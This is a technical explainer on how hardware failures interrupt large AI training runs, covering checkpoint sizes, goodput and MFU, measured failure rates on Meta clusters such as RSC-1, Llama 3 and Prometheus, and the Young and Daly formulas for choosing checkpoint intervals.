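# Hardware failures, checkpointing and the largest feasible AI training runs

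## How one failed chip stops a whole training run

In a training run, a cluster of specialised chips adjusts a large AI model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that make it up, over weeks or months. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs); Google uses its own design, the TPU. Individual chips rarely break, but a large cluster has so many that something in it breaks daily or even hourly. Because the chips work in step, one fault usually halts them all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, unexpected events stopped the job 419 times in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

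Engineers limit the work lost to each fault by periodically saving the run's state as a checkpoint and restarting from the latest one. Saving, restarting and repeating lost work all take cluster time that would otherwise go into training.

### One training step on many chips

Training proceeds in steps, which *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, divides into three parts. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they compute the gradient, which measures how much, and in which direction, a small change to each weight would change the error. Then a rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights. The next step starts from the updated weights, so steps cannot run in parallel, and a faster run needs more chips working on the same step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant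 HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a normal step at that scale takes about 20 seconds at Meta.

Large models have to be trained on many chips because they don't fit in the memory of one, even if speed is not a concern. A common training set-up needs 10 bytes of memory per parameter (a parameter is one weight), according to *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*. A TPU with 96 GB could therefore train a model of at most about 9 billion parameters, and fewer in practice, because intermediate results also take up memory. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so engineers split models of this size across chips. Tensor parallelism divides single weight matrices among several chips, and pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. A group of chips that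 together hold one full copy of the model is called a replica.

Data parallelism then adds speed by running many replicas at once, each on its own share of the batch. In the main phase of Llama 3 training, Meta split each matrix 8 ways and the layers 16 ways, so each replica used 128 GPUs, and it ran 128 replicas. Salpekar and colleagues' newer system has only 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs.

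At the end of a step the replicas must agree on one update, or their copies of the model would drift apart. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARe*, write the exchange as an average over N replicas:

ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here g₁ is the gradient that the first replica computed from its share of the data, and so on. This training is synchronous, meaning that every term has to arrive before any replica can update its weights.

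If one chip fails, its neighbours in the tensor-parallel group lack a piece of every matrix product and the later pipeline stages receive no input, so that replica never finishes its gradient. The other replicas finish theirs, then stall in the gradient exchange because the failed replica's gradient never arrives. A chip that still works but has become slow delays the run rather than stopping it, because each step lasts as long as its slowest participant. Meta's engineers found that a single straggler could slow down thousands of other GPUs.

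Some newer systems drop the missing term and average the rest. The usual communication software prevents this, as Salpekar and colleagues explain, because it needs a complete list of members when it starts and cannot change the list afterwards. Other designs avoid the common exchange altogether. In *FailBench*, Aljbab and Barrak (2026) killed one worker in a range of training set-ups on eight GPUs. Six set-ups halted completely and two kept going. In the first of these two, a central server applies each worker's update without waiting for the others. In the second, workers average their weights only with their neighbours. The second processed 17.9% more samples per second after the crash, but the model learned no faster. Recovery times from such a small cluster would not carry over to a large one, but the halting should, because it depends on which workers need results from which others.

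### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint has to contain the weights, the optimizer's internal state, the position in the training data and a few small items, such as the point reached in the learning-rate schedule, so that training can resume as if it had never stopped. Adam, which most accounts treat as the standard optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. Leaving these averages out would make the file much smaller, but *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that the training error can then spike when the run resumes.

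A checkpoint therefore holds three numbers per parameter, usually stored at 4 bytes each, or 12 bytes in all. This count goes back at least to *ZeRO* (2019), which put the total memory needed for mixed-precision training at 16 bytes per parameter. The other 4 bytes hold a working copy of the weight and its gradient, at 16 bits each. A checkpoint can omit both because the working copy is just the saved weight rounded to 16 bits, and the next training step computes new gradients.

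The research group Epoch AI calculates in *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* that a checkpoint of Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, takes up 4,860 GB. Some systems also save the 16-bit weights, which brings the total to 14 bytes per parameter, according to *TierCheck* (2026). A file for using the finished model is far smaller, since it needs only the weights at low precision. The system in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) writes 923 GB to resume training and about 225 GB to serve the model.

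Checkpoint size therefore depends on the number of parameters and hardly at all on the number of chips. Replicas hold the same weights and optimizer state, so in Meta's system only one of them writes these to the checkpoint. Each replica has a different position in the data, but recording it takes very little space. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes checkpoints that record each saved piece by its place in the whole model, so that a run can resume on a different layout of chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network. Builders of these models often quote the number of active parameters, which understates checkpoint size because a checkpoint has to hold all the parameters.

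### From the fault to the next useful step

When a GPU fails halfway through a step, operators or their software must first detect it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitoring software takes about a minute to detect a fault that produces an error message. Other faults produce no message. The chips wait, the job writes nothing to its logs, and without better monitoring the first sign is a timeout in the communication software, which may be set at 30 or 60 minutes. More than a tenth of the incidents at ByteDance gave no clear signal.

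Operators then have to find the faulty machine, which is difficult because all the machines stop together and most of them look equally stuck. Meta's tool records which exchanges each GPU has joined, builds a graph of what is waiting for what, and follows it to the GPU that is holding up the rest. When Meta's engineers injected about 1,500 failures into jobs of hundreds of GPUs, the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. ByteDance's software is less precise. It compares what every process was executing when the job hung, treats the large groups with matching records as healthy, and looks for a parallel group that the outliers have in common. It then removes that whole group, including some healthy machines, because a longer diagnosis would leave thousands of GPUs idle.

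Another machine has to replace the one that failed. The simplest method is for the job to release all its machines and request a new set from the scheduler. Keeping a few working spares outside the job is faster because they can join it immediately.

Then the chips rebuild their connections. The communication software fixed its list of chips at the start, so if even one chip is new, all of them must reconnect, which takes longer when there are more chips. Each machine also starts its training program, runs health checks and loads its part of the checkpoint. The first training step after that is slow because the software has to compile code and fetch the first batches of data. At Meta, this can stretch a 20-second step to several minutes.

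Training can now resume, but from an earlier point in the run. Meta's system ordinarily writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes. If the whole job goes back to that copy, it repeats up to 33 minutes of work, and about 17 minutes on average.

Epoch AI divides the lost time into three parts: saving checkpoints, recovering the system after an interruption, and repeating the steps since the last checkpoint. Saving more often increases the time spent on checkpoints but reduces the number of steps to repeat. The restart time, measured from the interruption until training steps resume, doesn't depend on how often the job saves.

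Invented round numbers show how the three add up. Suppose a job trains for 54 minutes, stops for 1 minute to save, and repeats. Once every five hours, a chip fails 15 minutes after a save, and the restart takes 10 minutes.

| Minutes on the clock | What happens | Minutes of training that count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–110 | Two full cycles of training and saving | 108 |
| 110–125 | Training, until a chip fails | 0 |
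| 125–135 | Restart | 0 |
| 135–300 | Three full cycles; the first 15 minutes repeat lost steps | 162 |
| Total: 300 | | 270 |

Of the 30 missing minutes, saving took 5, the lost steps 15 and the restart 10.

### Goodput, MFU and the size of a run

A run's goodput is the share of its allocated cluster time that goes into training steps that count. Here it is 270 out of 300 minutes, or 90%. Meta's Llama team called it effective training time and reported more than 90%, while Wan and colleagues call it ETTR, for effective training time ratio. Google uses the term goodput more broadly. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) multiplies three factors: how much of the time a job has all its chips at once, how much of that time goes into progress that reaches a checkpoint, and how close the program comes to its ideal speed. The second factor is the closest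 to goodput in the narrow sense, and the third belongs with a different measure.

That measure is model FLOP/s utilization, or MFU. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and chip makers advertise a peak number per second. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) defines MFU as the number of tokens (pieces of words) that a cluster processes per second, divided by the number it would process if every chip ran at its peak. Chips run well below their peak even when nothing is broken, because they wait for data from memory and from each other. Llama 3 training reached an MFU of 38 to 43%.

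MFU describes the speed while training is running, and goodput describes how much of the time it is running to any purpose. A cluster with 40% MFU and 90% goodput delivers

0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36,

or 36% of its theoretical peak. A better way of multiplying matrices would raise the first number and leave the second where it was. A faster restart would do the reverse.

Published figures do not always separate MFU from goodput. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady training and an average of 18% when the slow warm-up after restarts is included. Multiplying the 18% by a goodput figure that already treats warm-up as lost time would count that loss twice.

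With the two measures separate, the compute that goes into a model is a plain product:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × MFU × goodput × duration

Failures affect a forecast of training compute through one factor, goodput. An H100, the Nvidia GPU that Meta used for Llama 3, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. A hundred thousand of them running for 100 days at 40% MFU and 90% goodput would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 45% goodput, they would perform half that, or need 200 days to match it.

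Forecasters have mostly not modeled goodput separately. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies chips, time and peak speed by a single utilization rate, typically 30 to 50%. When Epoch AI broke down the past growth in training compute by source, it left out utilization because the data were few and the trend was small. Not modeling goodput separately does little harm while goodput stays around 90% or above, but it would matter a good deal if goodput fell as clusters grew.

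Goodput should fall somewhat as clusters grow, because failures arrive roughly in proportion to the number of chips. If the hypothetical job above ran on twice as many chips, it would have two interruptions in five hours instead of one, and at 25 minutes each its goodput would drop from 90% to about 82%. With four times the chips, goodput would be near 65%, and the cluster would do only about 2.9 times the work of the original. Engineers would respond by saving checkpoints more often and trying to speed up the restart, though restarting tends to take longer on a bigger cluster. With those changes, would goodput still fall fast enough with cluster size to limit the largest training run?

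## Failure rates, from one GPU to a whole cluster

The answer depends first on how often a cluster of a given size stops. A rough estimate takes one division. Suppose that one GPU, together with its share of the surrounding server, network and software, causes an interruption once in every m hours of running. A job on N GPUs accumulates N GPU-hours every hour, so it can expect N/m interruptions in that hour. The job's mean time between failures (MTBF), written M, is therefore

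M = m / N

Because m is measured in GPU-hours per interruption, it can be compared across clusters of different sizes. With an m of 50,000, close to Meta's rate for Llama 3, a single GPU would run for 5.7 years between interruptions. A server with eight GPUs would stop about every 260 days, a job on 16,384 GPUs every three hours, and a job on 100,000 GPUs every 30 minutes.

### Parts in series

Reliability theory gives the same formula when the GPUs are treated as parts in series, so the failure of any one stops the whole system. This derivation is longer, but it shows the assumptions behind the division.

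Suppose that a part is equally likely to fail in any hour, however long it has been running. The probability that it survives for t hours is then e^(−t/m). The job survives only if all N parts do, and if they fail independently, their probabilities multiply:

P(no interruption within t hours) = (e^(−t/m))^N = e^(−tN/m)

This is the curve for a single part with m/N in place of m. Operators of scientific supercomputers have long used the same model.

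The curve also describes how the gaps between interruptions vary. The Llama 3 job stopped every 3.1 hours on average. If its failures followed the curve, 28% of the 419 gaps were shorter than an hour, and about 16 were longer than ten hours.

When the parts differ, their failure rates add up. Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, give the parameters of a Meta cluster made of 72-GPU racks. Each rack has 36 trays with two GPUs apiece. A tray fails once in 20,000 hours, and a fault at the level of the rack occurs once in 10,000 hours. The rate for one rack is

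36/20,000 + 1/10,000 = 0.0019 failures per hour

or one failure every 526 hours. Multiplying by 72 gives about 37,900 GPU-hours per failure. The cluster has 1,024 racks, so if every GPU in it worked on one job, that job would stop about every 31 minutes.

### Young clusters, bad servers and shared faults

Real clusters depart from these assumptions, especially when they are new. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster in Ohio that now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs. In the first stage of its deployment, Prometheus had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), which relays The Register's account of Meta's post. Eight thousand GPUs accumulate 192,000 GPU-hours a day, so m was only 192 GPU-hours. A job on 8,000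 GPUs would have stopped about every 86 seconds, after four or five normal training steps.

Much of the trouble came from the links between GPUs. Fast connections join 72 GPUs in the new racks, compared with eight in Meta's older H100 servers. The new connections also span longer distances, and there are more than 600,000 in all. Even a small loss of signal quality made links drop and reconnect repeatedly. Meta began to monitor the links continuously and stress-test racks before putting them into service. Over the following year, interruptions fell by about 99%.

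When thousands of independent parts each fail rarely and their ages differ, their combined failures arrive almost at random, however ageing affects each part's chance of failing. If the whole cluster is new at once, or a software update changes every server on the same day, m can change over time, and the formula then holds only for the value m has at the time.

Even an established cluster's failure rate can change a good deal within a year. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, followed two Meta clusters for 11 months. RSC-1 had about 16,000 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100, and RSC-2 had about 8,000. The 30-day average on RSC-1 varied between roughly 2.5 and 17.5 failures per thousand servers per day, so m varied between about 77,000 and 11,000 GPU-hours. (The paper's text leaves out "thousand", but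 its overall average of 6.5 makes the unit clear.) Some of this variation came from better detection. The recorded failure rate tended to rise when the operators added a new health check, because the logs then included faults that had previously gone unnoticed.

Servers also differ in how often they cause failures. Kokolis and colleagues found 24 "lemon nodes" on RSC-1, servers that kept causing job failures but passed the ordinary health checks. They made up 1.2% of the cluster and affected 13% of its daily jobs. After Meta began detecting and removing such servers on both clusters, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%.

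Because some servers ("lemons") fail repeatedly, the failure rates of small jobs are a poor guide to those of large ones. A job on 1,024 GPUs uses 128 servers. If 1.2% of servers are lemons and the scheduler picks at random, about one such job in five will have no lemons, while a job that fills the cluster will have all of them.

Failures can be even more concentrated. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, studied a production cluster with thousands of GPUs. They found that the timing of serious GPU failures was close to random, so forecasting the hour of a failure did not work, but ranking servers by their past failures did help predict which ones would fail. The riskiest 5% of servers went on to have 64% of the failures. They failed at nearly 13 times the average rate, while the rest failed at about 0.4 times the average. Replacing that 5% with servers as good as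 the others would raise m about 2.6-fold, at least for these kinds of failure. The cluster simulator in *AIReSim* (2026) also allows for both systematic and random failures.

Chip failures are not always independent, because one fault can take out several chips together. Engineers call such a group of chips a failure domain. In Quirk and colleagues' racks, only one fault in 19 is at rack level, but it can remove 72 GPUs, while a tray fault removes two. Either fault interrupts a synchronous job only once, so calculating m from the number of lost GPUs would predict too many interruptions.

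Faults may also come in bursts. In late 2023 a driver bug was the main source of job failures on RSC-1, and in the summer of 2024 a handful of servers caused a spike in network-link failures on both clusters. Expected numbers of faults add up whether or not the faults are independent, so M = m/N can still give the right average over a year. But that average doesn't distinguish ten interruptions in one day, followed by nine days without any, from one interruption a day.

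### Failures, interruptions and planned stops

Some published rates count component failures, while others count interruptions. A component failure means that a part needs repair or replacement. An interruption is any unplanned event that stops the job, often without a broken part, such as a software bug, a server reboot or a network timeout. A part can also fail without interrupting the job, for example if it was a spare. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* defines its mean time between interruptions to include every interruption of a customer's work that the company's systems can observe.

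Planned stops are for maintenance, firmware updates and changes to the training set-up. They lose less work than unexpected interruptions because operators can save a checkpoint just beforehand. Tom's Hardware reports that Llama 3's training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and that 47 of those stops were planned. Counting the planned stops shortens the average gap between stops from 3.1 hours to 2.8. The distinction between planned and unexpected stops isn't always clear. Salpekar and colleagues list 42 cases of "host maintenance" among the unexpected interruptions of a job on about 32,000 GPUs.

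Kokolis and colleagues count failures more narrowly than Meta's Llama team. They include a failed job if the scheduler lost contact with a server or a critical health check raised an alarm around the time of the crash, but not if the crash came only from a user's own bug. The Llama 3 total includes 54 software bugs, and leaving them out would raise its m by about 15%, from about 50,700 GPU-hours to 58,200. That difference is small compared with the differences between clusters.

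### Measured rates

Most of the published figures are easy to convert to m, which is the number of GPU-hours divided by the number of interruptions in the same period. For example, 1,000 eight-GPU servers accumulate 192,000 GPU-hours a day. The last column applies M = m/N to a job on 100,000 GPUs, regardless of the size of the cluster behind each figure.

| Cluster or job | Published figure | Arithmetic | GPU-hours per interruption (m) | Gap at 100,000 GPUs |
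|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC-1, measured (Kokolis and colleagues) | 6.50 per 1,000 servers per day | 192,000 / 6.50 | 29,500 | 18 min |
| RSC-1, projected to 16,384 GPUs (Kokolis and colleagues) | One per 1.8 hours | 16,384 × 1.8 | 29,500 | 18 min |
| RSC-2, measured (Kokolis and colleagues) | 2.34 per 1,000 servers per day | 192,000 / 2.34 | 82,100 | 49 min |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 419 in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | 16,384 × 54 × 24 / 419 | 50,700 | 30 min |
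| Job on 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 192,000 / 2.3 | 83,500 | 50 min |
| Job on 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | One per 18 minutes | 100,000 × 0.3 | 30,000 | 18 min |
| Prometheus, first stage, about 2025 (ServerNews) | About 1,000 per 8,000 GPUs per day | 192,000 / 1,000 | 192 | 7 seconds |
| Prometheus, about a year later (ServerNews) | About 11 per 8,000 GPUs per day | 192,000 / 11 | 17,500 | 10 min |
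| Prometheus, Muse Wonder training (Lee and colleagues) | About 47,000 GPU-hours | None needed | 47,000 | 28 min |
| Prometheus, after further fixes, 2026 (Lee and colleagues) | More than 54,000 GPU-hours | None needed | 54,000 | 32 min |
| Prometheus, target (ServerNews) | 2 per 8,000 GPUs per day, or 100,000 GPU-hours | 192,000 / 2 | 96,000–100,000 | About 60 min |

Muse Wonder is Meta's newest family of large models. All the rows come from Meta, which has published far more on failure rates than its competitors, so the table may understate how much rates vary across the industry. The Llama 3 value slightly overstates reliability, since that job ran on *up to* 16,384 GPUs.

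Excluding the first stage of Prometheus and the press figure of 11 a day, m lies between about 30,000 and 84,000. Cluster design alone does not explain this range, because RSC-1 and RSC-2 had the same design and type of server but their rates differ by a factor of 2.8. Operators also replaced GPUs about three times as often on RSC-1, so the way they logged failures does not fully explain the difference. Kokolis and colleagues suggest that the work on RSC-1 strained its GPUs more.

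The table shows no sign that m gets worse as jobs grow. The 32,000-GPU job did better per GPU than Llama 3 did on half as many. The formula's central assumption, that interruptions rise in proportion to N, therefore looks reasonable so far, though a few jobs on different hardware are a weak test of it.

The generation of the hardware seems to matter more. Meta reached about 83,500 GPU-hours per interruption on a job whose hardware it had been debugging for some time. The job was the same size as the Llama 4 Behemoth run, which used 32,000 H100s according to Quirk and colleagues. Prometheus then started at 192 GPU-hours per interruption with newer chips and has climbed to 54,000. Its next racks, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, are due soon and may bring another round of early faults. The largest runs tend to use the newest chips, so forecasts for them should not use the best rate an older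 generation reached.

Lee and colleagues expect Prometheus to grow to about a million GPUs. A single job on all of them would stop every 3.2 minutes at a rate of one interruption per 54,000 GPU-hours, or every 6 minutes at the target rate. Meta now keeps eight of the 72 GPUs in each rack as spares, which shortens interruptions but doesn't prevent them.

### Figures that disagree

Three of these sources contain numbers that do not fit together.

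Kokolis and colleagues report an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, or about 8,100 GPU-hours per failure. Their overall rate for RSC-1 is one failure per 29,500 GPU-hours, which implies 28.8 hours between failures for jobs of that size. The 7.9-hour figure therefore can't follow the same 1/N scaling as their projection of 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs. It also conflicts with their result that jobs on about 4,000 GPUs failed roughly every 10 hours, since jobs four times as large should not last longer.

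One 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times in a loop, but that seems unlikely to explain the 7.9-hour average for jobs of this size. If the true average were 28.8 hours, 35 extra failures would lower it to 7.9 only if all these jobs had together run for about 380 hours, or 0.3% of the GPU time in the study. That seems too little, since jobs on 256 or more GPUs took up over half the time on both clusters. The average for eight-GPU jobs, 47.7 days or 9,200 GPU-hours, roughly agrees with the 1,024-GPU figure but not with the projection, perhaps because the two averages come from a different count of failures than the projection does.

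The discrepancy remains unresolved. The overall rate is the better guide for large jobs because it pools all jobs on more than 128 GPUs and is within about 40% of the result at 4,000 GPUs.

Salpekar and colleagues' figure of one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs matters more to forecasts. It is nearly three times the rate implied by their own 32,000-GPU job, which would mean a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. They first describe the 18-minute figure as an estimate from Meta's studies and later attribute it to production data.

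The arithmetic supports the first description. Their large experiments used "98K" GPUs, presumably 98,304, which is exactly six times 16,384. Dividing the RSC projection of 1.8 hours by six gives 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, so the figure probably comes from the older A100 cluster. The match is strong evidence but not proof, because a new 100,000-GPU cluster could also have failed this often in its early months.

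Salpekar and colleagues calculate that with a 10-minute restart, only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, would go into training. At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, the same restart would leave 40 of every 50 minutes, or 80%. Neither calculation includes the time for saving checkpoints or repeating lost steps. The 44% figure is a reasonable warning about a cluster as unreliable as RSC-1, but it does not apply at the lower failure rate that the same team measured on its own large job.

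For Prometheus, ServerNews reports about 11 interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs after a year of fixes, or 17,500 GPU-hours per interruption. Lee and colleagues' figure of 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption would mean only about 4 a day. A units error doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the two versions of the target, 2 a day and 100,000 GPU-hours, agree almost exactly.

Overcounting GPU-hours would not fully explain the gap either. Lee and colleagues' average uses wall-clock time, so it may include hours when the job was down, and it might include idle spares too. But with goodput above 85% in pre-training and eight spares in each rack of 72, these could inflate the average by only about a third, and the two numbers differ by a factor of 2.7. The 11 a day may describe an earlier date, or the whole cluster rather than just the Muse Wonder runs. Neither explanation is confirmed, so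 this discrepancy is also unresolved. The 47,000 figure is safer to use for a large training run because Meta ties it to specific runs.

### What stops a run

Salpekar and colleagues classify 678 interruptions of the 32,000-GPU job by cause, and the Llama 3 team published a similar list for its 419 interruptions. The table gives each cause's rate per million GPU-hours as well as its percentage, because a cause's share grows whenever other causes shrink. Llama 3 training used about 21.2 million GPU-hours in the 54 days. The larger job used about 56.6 million, if its list of causes and its average rate cover the same period.

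| Cause | Llama 3: number (share) | Per million GPU-hours | 32,000-GPU job: number (share) | Per million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 (35.3%) | 7.0 | 50 (7.4%) | 0.9 |
| GPU memory (HBM) | 72 (17.2%) | 3.4 | 155 (22.9%) | 2.7 |
| Software bug | 54 (12.9%) | 2.5 | 48 (7.1%) | 0.8 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8.4%) | 1.6 | 36 (5.3%) | 0.6 |
| All causes | 419 | 19.7 | 678 | 12.0 |

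(The Llama 3 team's own table puts faulty GPUs at 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.)

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the memory chips packaged with each GPU, was the most common cause of interruptions in the larger job. Its share rose from 17.2% to 22.9%, but it caused about a fifth fewer interruptions per GPU-hour than before. It moved to the top because faults in the GPU's processor became much rarer. Salpekar and colleagues credit this to work on specific kinds of failure and to removing misbehaving GPUs quickly.

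PCIe devices were the next most common cause, with 122 interruptions (18.0%). PCIe connects a server's main processor to its GPUs, storage drives and network cards. These faults had been negligible in the previous version of the job. Some involved storage drives, which a firmware bug could leave unable to accept new data, and others involved GPUs that reported errors on the connection. A few of these GPU cases might previously have been counted as GPU faults, but even if every PCIe fault were counted that way, the GPU fault rate would still have dropped from 7.0 to 3.0 per million GPU-hours.

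Timeouts in the communication software accounted for a further 9.0%, host maintenance for 6.2%, operating-system faults for 5.8% and reboots for 5.6%. Another 5.5% came from numerical errors, including silent data corruption, where a chip gives a wrong result without raising an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 of these to seven servers. Some investigations took several days.

They attribute 78% of all interruptions to hardware. The categories that are plainly hardware, from memory and PCIe devices to cooling, add up to only 443 events, or 65%, so the higher figure must include some ambiguous categories, such as timeouts or reboots.

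Logs often record the symptom of a failure rather than its cause. Kokolis and colleagues point out that a timeout may result from a broken cable, a bug in the training program or a server stuck loading data. One fault can also trigger several alarms. On RSC-1, 43% of PCIe errors coincided with a report that a GPU had lost its connection, and on RSC-2 63% did. An operator could reasonably classify such an event either way, so small differences between two lists of causes mean little. However, the eightfold drop in faulty GPUs is too large for differences in labeling alone to explain.

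Some causes are easier to remove than others. A driver patch or firmware update can fix a bug on every server at once, and operators can use tests to find and remove servers that keep failing. Memory errors are harder to eliminate. Kokolis and colleagues list their likely causes as heat, cosmic rays, and defects or wear in the memory itself, so some will occur at random in healthy servers however well operators maintain the cluster.

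## How often to save: the theory of the checkpoint interval

Once a run has started, its operators can do little about how often failures occur, but they can choose how often to save. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, Young (1974) complained that computer centres made this choice by rules of thumb "with no substantial justification", and derived a one-line formula to replace them. Engineers still use the formula for AI training.

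### Young's rule

Let t be the training time between one save and the next. Each save stops training for the checkpoint cost c, so saving takes up a fraction of about c/t. Failures come once every M on average, where M is the job's mean time between failures. A failure is equally likely to strike at any point between two saves, so on average it destroys t/2 of work. Repeating that work takes up a fraction t/(2M). Together the lost fraction is

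L(t) = c/t + t/(2M)

The slope of this curve is −c/t² + 1/(2M), which is zero when t² = 2cM. The best interval is therefore

t = √(2cM)

At that interval each term equals √(c/(2M)), and the smallest possible loss is

L = √(2c/M)

The two terms are equal at the optimum because their product, c/(2M), is the same for every t, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Making the interval 1% longer cuts the share of time spent saving by about 1% and raises the share spent repeating work by 1%, so lengthening it reduces the total as long as saving takes the larger share.

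*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the training of the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives the rule this way and gives the run's interval as 48 minutes. The rule would give exactly that interval for a job that fails once a day and loses 48 seconds to each checkpoint.

Young's derivation was longer. He assumed exponentially distributed failures, summed the time lost over every possible number of completed intervals, and dropped the small terms at the end. In his example, an IBM 360/50 took 15 seconds to save and failed every 14.7 hours on average. The rule gave an interval of 21 minutes, which implies a loss of about 2.4% of the machine's time.

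The interval doesn't have to be exact. If it is k times the best one, the loss is (k + 1/k)/2 times the minimum, so saving half as often as is optimal raises the loss by only a quarter. Errors in M matter even less, because the best interval depends on the square root of M. Misjudging M by a factor of two raises the loss by 6%. In *Checkpoint/Restart in Practice*, El-Sayed and Schroeder replayed years of failure logs from supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and found that the same error added 5 to 10% to the wasted time. On Meta's RSC-1 cluster, where the failure rate varied sevenfold within a year, a fixed interval suited to the middle of that range would never have raised the loss by more than about 12%, for example from 2.1% to 2.4%.

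With the interval set correctly, only a shorter checkpoint time c or fewer failures can reduce the loss further. The loss grows with the square root of c, so halving the loss requires a fourfold cut in c. *GoCkpt* (2025) concludes from a similar model that the real bottleneck is the time to save and load each checkpoint, rather than the interval.

### The Llama 3 run

Epoch AI applies the formula to Llama 3. Writing 4,860 GB to storage at 2 TB per second takes 2.43 seconds, which serves as c. At 50,000 GPU-hours per interruption, 16,384 GPUs have an M of 3.05 hours, or 10,986 seconds. The best interval is then

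√(2 × 2.43 × 10,986) = 231 seconds

or a little under 4 minutes, and the loss is √(2 × 2.43 / 10,986), or 2.1%. Other intervals would have cost more:

| Training time between saves | Saving, c/t | Repeating, t/(2M) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.1% | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| 3.9 minutes | 1.05% | 1.05% | 2.1% |
| 15 minutes | 0.3% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 16.4% | 16.5% |

The last row shows the rule of thumb that El-Sayed and Schroeder kept hearing from supercomputer operators, "checkpoint once every hour". Following it would have wasted nearly eight times as much of this run as using Young's interval.

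Epoch AI describes the 2.1% as time spent on "checkpointing and failure recovery", but the formula contains no restart time. Cappello, Casanova and Robert (2009), in *Checkpointing vs. Migration for Post-Petascale Machines*, add it. Every interruption costs a restart of length R as well as the repeated work, so the loss becomes

L(t) = c/t + t/(2M) + R/M

The new term doesn't contain t, so it doesn't change the best interval. It adds R/M to the loss however often the job saves.

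Epoch AI estimates in a footnote that recovery takes about 5 minutes, the time for 128 replicas each to read a full copy of the checkpoint through the same 2 TB per second. Five minutes out of every 3.05 hours is 2.7%, more than saving checkpoints and repeating lost work combined, and brings the total lost time to 4.8%. The real restart probably took longer, since this estimate leaves out finding the fault, replacing the machine and reconnecting the rest. Meta reported more than 90% effective training time, which is consistent with an average restart of up to about 15 minutes if Epoch AI's value of c is right and nothing else took time.

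### Daly's fuller model

Young's formula is a first-order approximation: it assumes that failures are rare compared with everything else that happens in the job. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, removed that assumption. If failures are exponentially distributed, the expected total time is

total time = M e^(R/M) (e^((t+c)/M) − 1) T/t

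T is the number of hours the job would need if it never failed or saved. M is the mean time between failures, R is the restart time, c is the time to save a checkpoint, t is the training time between saves, and e is the constant equal to about 2.718. The job must complete T/t intervals, and the rest of the formula is the expected time for one interval, including failed attempts.

The formula can be derived from one fact about random failures. If a job needs an unbroken stretch of length s and must restart it after every failure, the expected time to finish is M(e^(s/M) − 1). This is barely more than s when s is short compared with M, but it rises to 1.7M when s equals M and 19M when s is 3M.

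To complete an interval, the job must train for t and save for c without a failure, so s = t + c. On average this takes e^(s/M) − 1 failed attempts, and each of them leads to a restart. A restart is itself an unbroken stretch, of length R, so it takes M(e^(R/M) − 1) on average. Adding the attempts and the restarts gives

M(e^(s/M) − 1) + (e^(s/M) − 1) × M(e^(R/M) − 1) = M e^(R/M) (e^(s/M) − 1)

which is the expression in Daly's formula. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, prove a more general version.

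R appears only in the factor e^(R/M), which multiplies the total by the same amount whatever the interval, so the best interval doesn't depend on R. The literature is confusing on this point because simpler derivations leave R in the answer. Daly's first-order version gives √(2c(M + R)), while a later refinement in *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (Aupy, Robert and colleagues, 2013) gives √(2c(M − R)), with the opposite sign for R. Both are close to Young's rule when R is small compared with M, and their disagreement comes from the approximations.

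In *SPARe*, Lee and colleagues argue that Young's and Daly's formulas suit jobs that lose most of their time to repeated work. For jobs that lose most of their time to restarts, they use a different interval, which maximizes the share of time the system is available. They are right that restarts waste more time than repeated work on a very large cluster. But under Daly's assumptions, no interval finishes the job sooner than Daly's, however long a restart takes.

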